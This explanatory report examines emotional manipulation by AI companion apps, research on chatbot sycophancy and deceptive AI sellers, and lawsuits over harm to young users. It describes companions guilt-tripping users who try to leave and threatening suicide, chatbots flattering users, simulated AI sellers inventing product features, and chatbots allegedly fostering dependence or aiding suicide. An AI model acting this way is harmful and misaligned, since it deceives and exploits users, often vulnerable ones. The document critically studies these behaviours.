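For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who were between 18 and 25 when they began romantic relationships with AI companions. Most of them also shared extracts from their chats. Guilt comes up repeatedly in their accounts, though it played no part in the experiments.

One woman's AI companion kept asking whether she really loved it or only needed something from it. She swore that she loved it, but its replies still expressed doubt. She came to think that it could feel alive only when she was talking to it, and she was still in the relationship after more than a year. Another woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support. Her companion's farewell made her "second-guess everything", but she eventually left.

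The most extreme case happened on Character.AI, which families of young users have sued. A 21-year-old woman started a relationship with a character that another user had based on a book. The character insulted her and told her to change her dress before a party. When she wanted to break up, it threatened to kill itself. She left and said she was now scared to try another AI relationship. Competitors therefore lost a possible customer too, even those whose chatbots would have let her leave.

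Others put up with behaviour they disliked. When another Character.AI user visited her boyfriend, her companion sent phone notifications asking why she was with somebody else. She told the interviewers she wasn't a fan of this, but she had not ended her relationship with the companion.

General-purpose chatbots sometimes behaved in similar ways once people treated them as partners. When a man mentioned to his ChatGPT-based companion that he was tired of studying, the reply raised the possibility that he would stop talking to it when his life got better. He responded by asking the companion what was worrying it.

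These interviews can't show how common such behaviour is or how many people it keeps from leaving. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly among people who had posted about their AI relationships, and they had no comparison group. Ten of the 16 participants were still in their relationship, but some valued it for reasons unrelated to manipulation. One man, who is autistic, said his companion's understanding was well worth the $40 he paid. Still, the accounts suggest that an experiment with strangers may underestimate how well a plea works and how much distress it causes.

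### Mild and aggressive dark patterns

Research on ordinary websites had already found that mild manipulation provokes less backlash. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested how far dark patterns could push people into buying something they didn't want. They told American adults taking a survey that they had been signed up for a data protection plan that would be free at first and then cost a monthly fee. Participants could accept or decline the plan.

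Luguri and Strahilevitz varied how hard it was to decline. In the mild version, the screen recommended accepting and hid the refusal behind a button marked "Other options". People who clicked that button had to state they did not want to protect their data. The aggressive version also included up to three more screens of information, each with a ten-second countdown, and a confusing final question.

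Strahilevitz (2022) gave the results in slides for California's privacy regulator. Of the people shown the plain version, 11% accepted, compared with 26% for the mild version and 42% for the aggressive one. The share who abandoned the survey was 1.5% with the mild version and 11% with the aggressive one. About 6% expressed anger after either the plain or the mild version, and 13% did after the aggressive one.

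If everyone who abandoned the survey counts as declining, the mild version added about 140 sign-ups per 1,000 people and drove 15 away, while the aggressive version added about 260 and drove 111 away. A seller therefore has to give up some future goodwill to get more sales now. The companion-app experiments found no such tradeoff, since the hint kept people longer than restraint did and annoyed them less.

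A second experiment, with 3,777 people, again found no backlash against mild dark patterns. Participants were in a better mood when the price was in small grey print, or when the screen falsely claimed that only three trial memberships were left. Some participants were asked whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan. A third of them accepted, but only half of those who accepted realised they had.

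Someone who signs up for a paid plan by mistake will probably find out when the first charge appears on a bank statement. A companion-app user gets no comparable notice that a hint kept them on the app for an extra ten minutes last week. Companies may therefore get away with mild manipulation for longer in a conversation than at a checkout.

Warning people doesn't fully solve the problem either. University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes a later experiment by Strahilevitz and others in which more than 1,700 people signed up for a realistic but fake streaming service. The researchers told half of them to choose the most private settings available. Dark patterns still led many of these people to give up privacy.

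### Pressure on the apps to change

De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that companies should seriously consider whether to keep using these tactics, or "maybe only using some of them rather than others". A company worried only about its reputation could use the research to choose which tactics to keep. It could stop using restraint and pleas, use more hints, and end up with users who stay longer and complain less.

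It is unclear whether any of the five apps has changed how it handles goodbyes since the researchers published their results. Karpas mentioned no such change when reporting on the work in August 2026. All the experiments on goodbyes described here come from one research team, so an independent replication would make the findings more secure.

American lawmakers have introduced hundreds of bills on chatbot safety, but Karpas reports that most rely on disclosure, such as regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told her that nearly all users already know this and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond. The hint in the Jessie experiment worked even though participants knew they were talking to an AI companion.

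Some dating apps have used a similar tactic, sending people messages saying that someone liked them to bring them back or sell them a subscription. According to Chen and Hiniker, Match Group did this and is now under a permanent order from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator. The order restricts deceptive advertising and requires clearer disclosures and simpler cancellation.

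Rules against particular designs have limits too. Strahilevitz helped draft California's privacy regulations on dark patterns and has been studying their effects. The University of Chicago Law School reports that the regulations are working, but that companies are exploiting gaps in them and inventing dark patterns that regulators did not anticipate.

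## Whether competition rewards honest chatbots

If users could switch chatbots quickly and for free, it seems that a competitor could win them from a manipulative company by offering an honest product. This would work only if users who tried both chatbots chose the honest one and selling it was profitable. Experiments on users' preferences have had mixed results. In economists' models and simulated markets, competition can reward flattery or deception in several ways.

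### How people rate a chatbot that takes their side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested reactions to flattery in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some got a version of GPT-4o that took their side about as readily as commercial chatbots do, while the others got one that disapproved of what they had done.

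People whose chatbot took their side rated its answers 9% higher for quality. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. But they were 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Nobody can say who was at fault in these conflicts, but flattery had the same effects in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in disputes in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong.

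One of those experiments may help explain why so many users wanted GPT-4o back after GPT-5 replaced it. The experiment varied how warm an answer was separately from how much it agreed with the user. Agreement raised people's ratings and made them more inclined to return, while a warm, informal tone made almost no difference. This suggests users valued GPT-4o's agreement more than its friendliness, although reading one answer about an imagined dispute is very different from losing a chatbot after months of use.

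Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Their experiments don't fully support this, because they compared a sycophantic chatbot with a disapproving one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, shows that the disapproving chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few companies would sell such a chatbot. A tactful one that sided with users when they were right would probably get better ratings. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test a neutral chatbot, and say that people often read neutral answers as approval.

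The earlier version also reports that participants described the chatbot as objective or fair about equally often whether or not it flattered them. This is a more serious obstacle for an honest competitor, because people who mistake flattery for an impartial opinion have no reason to look for a better source.

### Flattering advice that still informs

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied advice on more practical matters and reached a more reassuring result. Each of their 1,510 American participants faced ten of 30 tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, investing some money or deciding how much to give a stranger. For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then got, at random, no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Those with a chatbot talked to it for about three minutes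 before making their decision.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a chatbot, the two groups' average choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations, and the ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected such a chatbot to widen the gap. In tasks with a correct answer, people also made smaller errors after chatting.

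The likely reason is that a slanted conversation still contains information. Almost four in ten of the chatbot's arguments went against the user's leaning. Users who expect flattery can also discount it, as people do with a friend who praises everything. This fits the finding that choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users. People who keep using a mildly flattering chatbot may therefore be choosing sensibly rather than being fooled.

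More flattery made the advice less useful. When the share of supporting arguments rose to 77%, the two groups' choices barely converged, though they didn't diverge. Participants also rated this version slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment on five-point scales. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot in a later task, a difference that could be due to chance. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised that likelihood by about 5 points, so users cared more about a better model than about the extra flattery.

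Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the average has shown no clear trend since 2024. They conclude that market forces are not increasing sycophancy and that companies may already offer about as much of it as users want. But competition among the 17 companies has not eliminated sycophancy either. The researchers used their own instructions for every model and rated only its first reply, so the comparison would miss flattery that builds up over a long conversation or comes from the way a companion app sets up its characters.

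The two sets of experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. People may dislike both chatbots that condemn them and chatbots that flatter them more than they are used to, and today's chatbots may be near the most popular level of flattery. The subject also matters, because many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks paid participants for good decisions, while participants discussing old quarrels earned nothing by admitting fault. In OpenAI's A/B test, users came back more often to the more flattering version, so the most popular level may be higher in daily life than in a paid study.

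Neither team tested a chatbot as friendly as today's but readier to tell users they are wrong, which is what an honest competitor would sell. If people came to prefer it after some weeks of use, Cheng and colleagues' pessimism about the market would be mistaken. If they went back to the flattering one, the market would still favor today's level of flattery, even without demand for more.

### When a company flatters to look reliable

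Klein and Leffler argue that a firm is honest because it wants to keep its reputation. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show mathematically that this motive can itself produce flattery, even if users get no pleasure from being agreed with.

In their model, a company advertises how well its chatbot does on, say, mathematics. A user asks about something else and doesn't know how reliable the chatbot is there. The company wants it to look as reliable as advertised. Suppose she believes her house is worth $500,000, and the chatbot finds evidence that points to $600,000. An honest answer combines the two:

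answer = her belief + β × (evidence − her belief)

The weight β is close to 1 when the chatbot's evidence is precise and close to 0 when it is poor. A chatbot advertised as having β = 0.97 would answer $597,000 if it were that good. If its β for house prices is only 0.3, its honest answer is $530,000. Reliable chatbots therefore depart further from what users already think, which gives a weak one an incentive to exaggerate so that it looks reliable. If users never check, the best policy in the model is to multiply every departure from the user's belief by √(0.97/0.3), or about 1.8, which turns $530,000 into $554,000. If users check a random quarter of all answers, the best multiplier falls to 1.19, which lowers the answer to $536,000.

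So far the company has no reason to flatter users, but it gains one if they check surprising answers more often than unsurprising ones. A check hurts a weak chatbot on average, even when it answers honestly, because its answers tend to be further from the truth than its advertised quality suggests. The company can avoid some checks by moving answers towards what the user already believes.

When the advertised quality is close to perfect, the company does best with the answer that minimizes the chance of a check multiplied by the average squared error a check would reveal. Suppose the chatbot's honest estimates are typically off by $40,000, and the user checks 30% of answers that match her belief, plus another 5 percentage points for every $10,000 between the answer and her belief. With errors in thousands of dollars, an honest answer has an average squared error of 40², or 1,600, and shifting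 it by $10,000 adds 10², or 100.

| Answer | Chance of a check | Average squared error | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $540,000 | 50% | 1,700 | 850 |
| $530,000 (honest) | 45% | 1,600 | 720 |
| $520,000 | 40% | 1,700 | 680 |
| $510,000 | 35% | 2,000 | 700 |
| $500,000 (full agreement) | 30% | 2,500 | 750 |

The best of these answers is $520,000. Moving $10,000 towards the user's belief adds little to the error and avoids some checks, but agreeing completely would make the error too large if the answer were checked. In one of Cheng and Reshidi's own examples, where the chance of a check rises from zero to a quarter as answers become more surprising, the company shifts about 85% of answers towards the user's belief.

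The result depends on how people check answers. If they checked all answers equally often, the company would exaggerate instead, and Cheng and Reshidi prove that no pattern of checking makes complete honesty the company's best policy. The company also flatters less if the chatbot is nearly as good on the user's topic as advertised. If the user already knew how reliable the chatbot was on that topic, the company would gain nothing by distorting its answers. Independent tests of chatbots on law, medicine or house prices, not just mathematics, might therefore help more than urging people to check more.

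The model is not evidence that any company trains its chatbot this way. Cheng and Reshidi cite research in which language models accepted a user's wrong answer more often on international law than on elementary mathematics, and their theory can explain such differences between topics. A simpler explanation is that language models are better at elementary mathematics and so better able to detect a user's mistake.

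### What chatbots have in common with newspapers

An older theory about the news reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2005; final version 2006), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro studied why news outlets slant their reports. As Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* explains, they found that an outlet may do so because it wants readers to think it accurate, even if readers have no wish to see their beliefs confirmed.

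Suppose a new medicine has an 80% chance of being safe, and readers know this. A perfectly informed outlet will report "safe" 80% of the time. A weaker outlet that honestly reports information that is right 70% of the time will say "safe" only 62% of the time (out of 100 medicines, 70% of the 80 safe ones plus 30% of the 20 unsafe ones). It will say "unsafe" 38% of the time, compared with 20% for the perfectly informed outlet. If readers initially think an outlet is equally likely to be either kind, a report of "unsafe" lowers the chance they give it of being perfectly informed to 34%, while "safe" raises it to 56%. The weaker outlet can protect its reputation by reporting "safe" in about half of the cases where its information indicates "unsafe".

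Cheng and Reshidi's weak chatbot exaggerates when checks are random, whereas this outlet conforms to what its readers believe. The difference arises because the two models involve different kinds of question. When there are only two possible answers, a well-informed source agrees with a sensible reader more often than a poorly informed source does. When the answer is a number on a scale, the well-informed source moves further from the reader's guess. Chatbots answer both kinds of question, so a company concerned about its reputation might flatter users on the first kind and exaggerate on the second.

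Gentzkow and Shapiro also found that competition can reduce slant. In their model, outlets slant the news less when readers get independent evidence of the truth, which rival outlets with separate owners can provide. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Jesse Shapiro on media bias* (2006), an outlet loses reputation and profit when other sources prove that it distorted the news. Slant should therefore be worse on stories whose outcome takes time to emerge.

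This remedy works less well for chatbots. Anyone can compare two newspapers' accounts of the same event and notice a contradiction, but a chatbot answers in private, so a rival company can't correct it. If a user asks a second chatbot but describes her quarrel in the same one-sided way, it will probably lean towards her too, as all the models in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison did. She would then take two flattering answers for independent confirmation. The theory also predicts the most slant on slow-moving stories, and much personal advice resembles them, because years may pass before anyone can tell whether leaving a job or a marriage was a mistake. Competition would help more if users worded their questions neutrally, or if outsiders published comparisons of how different chatbots answer the same question.

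### Why exposing a rival may not pay

An honest company could try to win customers by telling them how its rivals manipulate them. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson (2006) explained why this can fail even when customers understand the message. Their examples include cheap printers with expensive ink and hotel rooms with costly extras.

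The same argument applies to a companion app. Suppose an app costs $10 a month per user to run. Its characters coax half of the users, the naive ones, into spending $20 a month on virtual gifts that they would refuse if they saw through the tactic. These purchases average $10 per user, which covers the cost, so competition pushes the subscription price down to zero. The other half ignore the characters' pleas, which bother them as much as losing $4 a month would, and the naive users' purchases fund their free use of the app.

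An honest app without such characters has to charge $10. Suppose it runs adverts that explain the trick. A previously naive user who understands them can pay $10 for the honest app, or keep using the free one and ignore the pleas, an annoyance she would pay only $4 to avoid. She stays with the free app, so the honest company has paid for adverts that won it no customers. If the campaign reached nearly everyone, the free app would lose its gift income and have to start charging. But every other honest app would also benefit, without having paid for the campaign.

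An informed user chooses the honest app only if she would pay more than the $10 price difference to avoid having to resist the manipulation. That difference equals the share of naive users multiplied by the amount each of them loses. Under this theory, manipulation is therefore most likely to survive competition when there are many naive users and informed ones can easily avoid the harm. But emotional manipulation may be hard to resist even for users who recognise it. A user who knew that she would keep buying gifts anyway would rather pay $10 than $20, so a competitor could profit by offering such users an honest app.

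In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a market with hidden fees in which language models played both the customers and the sellers. Six car rental firms charged about $70 a day for a car that cost them $80, and made up the difference with a refuelling charge and an add-on that customers paid for unless they cancelled it. Huang and Xiao calculated that a newcomer without hidden fees could have beaten these firms from the start. When half of the customers got an AI assistant that could cancel the add-on, the firms cut their fees and raised the daily rate by about $4.40.

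A forecast based on simple behavioural rules predicted that customers without an assistant would pay $3.60 a day more. In the simulation, the increase was $0.38, too small to distinguish from zero. This seems only weakly encouraging for honest competitors, because Gabaix and Laibson's argument depends on customers who don't look at the terms, and the simulation had few of them. The simulated customers read the rental terms on 82.5% of days, whereas in field research cited by Huang and Xiao, between 0.1% and 1% of real shoppers opened a licence agreement.

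### AI sellers and simulated buyers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how training AI sellers to compete for customers affected their honesty. Two small language models, Qwen and Llama, each wrote pairs of sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Another model played 20 customers with different personalities, who chose the pitch they preferred. The researchers trained the sellers on the winning pitches, then tested them on new products and used a separate model to look for claims that misrepresented the product.

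In the version that El and Zou emphasise, Llama's pitches beat those of its untrained version about 56% of the time, and misrepresentation rose by 14%, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more in a thousand. In two of the three runs of the check, the rate was 2.54% both before and after training. With another training method, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by more than half, from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its sales barely changed. The evidence that deception increased sales is therefore weak.

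The same researchers trained models to write social media posts that attract more engagement, a goal closer to a chatbot company's. This kind of training can make a model less honest, but it doesn't always. Qwen's rate of false information almost tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of by life story, misleading sales pitches still became more common, but most of the other increases shrank or disappeared.

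Simulated buyers can resemble real ones in their first reaction. When El and Zou showed real people pairs of descriptions from the trained and untrained Llama, the people preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, almost the same share as in the simulation. But neither the people nor the simulated buyers received a product, so no one could find out that a phone case wasn't silicone or refuse to buy from that seller again. The study measures the incentive to deceive when sellers have no reputation to protect. El and Zou note that real users might know enough to punish invented claims, which could reduce or reverse the effect.

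A later simulation, in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), added that missing punishment. Language models wrote listings for products from real catalogues, with 30 sellers competing over several rounds. Although the sellers were told to be honest, often most of the features they added under competitive pressure were false. Other language models acted as buyers, and they chose a listing with one invented feature over the honest version at least 80% of the time.

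The platform in this market can't check the products. It sees only complaints, some of them from satisfied customers who complain by mistake. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that lowers a seller's rating, and with it the seller's sales:

penalty = c × (1 + 3.6 × rating) × (complaint rate − 7.5%)

The rating runs from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. A seller whose complaint rate is below 7.5% receives no penalty, which protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. For the same excess of complaints, the penalty is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a rating of 1 as for one with a rating of 0, on the assumption that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, but lost between 4% and 11% of them under the other penalties tested.

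The penalty protected buyers by steering them away from dishonest sellers, but on its own it did little to stop those sellers from inventing features, even as their ratings fell. They improved only when the researchers added a note after each fall that prompted the seller to reconsider why it might have lost sales. With a lasting reminder of this kind, the share of false additions fell by about 60 percentage points for the two worst models and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Explaining in advance the link between lying and lost sales was much less effective.

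The sellers in Klein and Leffler's theory need no such prompt, because they work out for themselves what cheating will cost them. A chatbot company is probably closer to the theory than these AI sellers, since its managers watch sales and look for reasons when sales fall. But a company that uses automated tests to choose its next model could behave more like the AI sellers, unless someone makes sure the tests account for customers it loses later.

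The penalty also works only if misled buyers complain more often than satisfied ones. Suppose 30% of misled buyers complain and 5% of satisfied buyers do so by mistake. A seller who misleads everyone has six times the complaint rate of an honest one, so the platform can tell them apart. If only 5% of misled buyers complain, the two sellers have the same complaint rate and no penalty based on complaints can work. A buyer who finds that a "waterproof" speaker isn't waterproof has an obvious reason to complain, but someone whose chatbot has persuaded them that they were right in a quarrel may give it a high rating.

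## Lawsuits over harm to young chatbot users

A teenager attached to a chatbot is unlikely to complain about it, but a parent who later reads the conversations may sue. Since October 2024, families have sued Character.AI and OpenAI over the deaths of teenagers, and state governments later filed their own suits. These cases raise a company's legal costs (F in the calculation of whether restraint is profitable) and can raise the chance of exposure (p) by making private conversations and internal documents public.

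Most of the claims are still allegations. The best-known case ended in a settlement before trial, and state governments brought most of their cases only in autumn 2026.

### Garcia's suit against Character.AI

Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021 as a place to chat with characters, most of which other users create. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that investors valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue. In 2024 the founders and dozens of employees moved to Google as part of a deal in which Google paid $2.7 billion.

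Weeks later, in October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February. She alleged that his long, intimate exchanges with the app's characters led to his death. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also objected to a memory feature that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

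She sued mainly under product liability law, which can require a company to pay damages if its product injures someone because of a defective design or a missing warning. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing partly that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's words as free speech. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but let most of the case proceed. Futurism quotes her finding that the defendants "fail to articulate" why words strung together by a language model are speech.

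Conway allowed the product liability claims so far as they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas its characters expressed. This distinction matters for manipulation because a character's insistence that it is human is arguably a design decision, like a missing age check, whereas an opinion the character voices may not be.

At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. Conway therefore did not find that the app had caused a death. Payne (2025) noted in *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* that the judge had rejected the free-speech defence "at least for now". In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, the law professor Eric Goldman predicted that the ruling would encourage more suits, but added that such early victories might give plaintiffs false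 hope.

Court filings in January 2026 showed that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia before a verdict, and with families in several other states, on undisclosed terms. A settlement with families doesn't prevent a state from suing, and Kentucky did so the same month. Its attorney general alleged that the app encourages suicide, isolation and "psychological manipulation" and exposes minors to sexual content.

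### The end of teenagers' chats and the bankruptcy

On 29 October 2025, between the ruling and the settlement, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for people under 18 by 25 November. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. The company said it had acted after recent news reports and questions from regulators.

The ban may have cost Character.AI little. The company said that minors made up less than 10% of its users. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites the chief executive's later statement to the bankruptcy court, according to which monthly revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million, while computing cost $10 million a month in 2025. If minors accounted for a tenth of both, they brought in at most $530,000 a month and cost $1 million to serve. Cutting them off would then have saved money in the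 short run, although it also removed people who might have become paying adults.

No published figures compare the company's revenue just before and after the ban, and the available user numbers don't help much. Kentucky's complaint gives more than 20 million monthly users, while The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives 21 million accounts, some of which may be inactive.

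The product changed for adults too. 404 Media described new content filters, age verification, many adverts and a replacement model that one user called "lobotomized". It blamed these changes on high costs and tighter regulation, so any loss of adult users would be hard to attribute to the lawsuits alone.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". But Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported that by the company's own account the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, more than it had ever earned in a month. The lawsuits probably hastened the company's failure.

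The bankruptcy also shows a limit of legal penalties, which is that a company can't pay more than it has. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists the winning bids as just over $32 million for the app and $20 million from Disney, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The two bids add up to about 5% of the company's 2023 valuation. The owners of such a business would therefore fear a $500 million judgment no more than a $60 million one. Garcia improved her chances of being paid by also suing Google.

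The app may continue to operate without its old liabilities. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, examined an earlier contract with the winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. The contract required a court order that the buyer was not liable for "any user interactions" before the sale, and it included no promise from the buyer about safety or privacy afterwards.

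State governments have had some influence on the sale. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 40 state attorneys general intervened, citing 2.1 million American accounts whose owners had said they were under 18 (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). Under the terms announced in December, the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of minors. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

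### The Raine suit and OpenAI's safeguards

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. On 26 August his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for negligence and wrongful death. According to Asianet Newsable's summary, they alleged that their son had discussed his plan at length with ChatGPT. Their complaint also alleged that the chatbot had encouraged him to depend on it and drawn him away from his family.

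OpenAI acknowledged in a statement the same day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, but in its formal reply in November it denied causing Raine's death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its protections.

Within a week of the suit, OpenAI promised parental controls and said it would send sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before they answer. The controls, released on 29 September, let parents set hours when a teenager can't use ChatGPT, switch off its memory and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The company also began developing a way to estimate users' ages from their behaviour, since a teenager can claim to be an adult.

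On 6 November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven suits against OpenAI on behalf of teenagers and adults. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) quotes their allegation that the company released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". If the plaintiffs can prove that OpenAI received these warnings, a design that was good for engagement becomes evidence that the company knowingly took a risk.

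Private lawsuits have continued, including some over violence by ChatGPT users. The Guardian (2026) reported 30 suits by victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, who allege that ChatGPT induced the attack. An official investigation in the United States covers a shooting in April 2025 and a separate homicide at the University of South Florida in 2026. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had given only factual answers available from public sources.

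Causation will be the hardest issue in many of these cases. People who confide in a chatbot about suicide are often already in danger, so a family has to show that the person would probably have lived if the chatbot had behaved differently. A company can point to other causes, such as illness or trouble at school. The family can respond with logs of all the person's conversations with the chatbot, a record that someone trying to prove harm from a newspaper or television programme would not have.

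### State suits over safety claims

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. Florida had done so in June, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas has also sued. According to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the eight cases rest mainly on consumer protection law, which forbids a company to sell a dangerous product and lie about it. A state can therefore focus on what OpenAI knew and what it told the public, instead of proving the cause of each death.

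*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the states' allegations against the company. The states say OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, partly through an age rating of 12 or 13 and over, even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They say its sycophancy and imitation of human emotion manipulate users to increase engagement and dependence. They also say the company collected children's data without proper consent. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents what they had told it (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

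No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide and sex. Fortune noted that all the incidents in the complaints may predate that version. But the week before the states sued, Common Sense Media said some of the teen version's protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product.

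The states are following a strategy that succeeded against Meta's social networks. In New Mexico, a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children. In August 2026, a judge ordered another $567 million in relief, bringing the total to $942 million. New Mexico's law allows at most $5,000 per violation, so the jury's figure implies at least 75,000 violations. Such penalties grow with the number of people affected, and ChatGPT has a huge number of users.

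Meta also reached agreements with nearly all the states that month. AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts their potential cost at about $18 billion, and they also involve numerous changes to Facebook and Instagram. The two outcomes give a rough idea of what OpenAI might face. The New Mexico total is about $450 per resident, and the national total is about $53 per American. For the eight states' roughly 24 million residents, those rates give $11 billion and $1.3 billion. OpenAI's annualised revenue was more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, so $11 billion is more than six months' revenue and $1.3 billion is between three and four weeks'. Neither figure is a forecast, because state laws differ and OpenAI may win. Platformer expects OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech and that the people harmed were already in crisis.

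Consumer protection law is limited as a remedy for manipulation because it punishes companies for the gap between what they say and what they sell, and they can narrow that gap by saying less. A company that advertised its app as addictive and unsuitable for children would be harder to sue for deception. The states are therefore also asking the courts to order changes to ChatGPT itself.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

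On 14 August 2025 Reuters published extracts from an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages setting out for staff and contractors what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The rules allowed the chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine, whereas most claims in the lawsuits have not been established. The company said the passages were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

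Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the next day. Texas announced one into Meta's chatbots and Character.AI on 18 August, and a week later 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would answer for harm to children. On 29 August Meta said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with them. It also limited which AI characters teenagers could use. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to all AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls.

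Investors seemed unconcerned at first. Meta's shares rose by less than 0.5% both on the day of the report and on the next day. They fell about 2.3% on Monday 18 August, the day of the Texas announcement, while the S&P 500 hardly moved. If the unexplained part of Meta's daily return typically varies by 1.5%, as assumed earlier for Alphabet, a fall of that size is not unusual. It still reduced the company's market value, which was almost $2 trillion, by about $45 billion. Even if investors had learned that Meta was certain to pay an $18 billion penalty, the share price would have fallen by less than 1%, which a single-day event study could easily miss.

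The lawsuits also made internal documents public. In January 2026, a court released documents from New Mexico's case suggesting that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had approved minors' access to companion chatbots despite warnings from safety staff. Meta said the state had picked its evidence selectively. Without a lawsuit, such documents usually become public only if an employee leaks them, as presumably happened with the rules Reuters obtained.

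### Which pressure came first

The dates of the main changes give some indication of what prompted them:

| Date | Change | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Character.AI announces suicide-prevention messages and stricter limits for minors | Garcia sued the same day |
| 12 December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for minors | Two Texas families had sued three days earlier |
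| August 2025 | Meta deletes the rules on romantic talk with children | Reuters had asked about them |
| 29 August 2025 | Meta restricts its chatbots' conversations with teenagers | Reuters' report, Hawley's inquiry and the attorneys general's letter, all within 15 days |
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI promises parental controls within a month | The Raine family had sued a week earlier |
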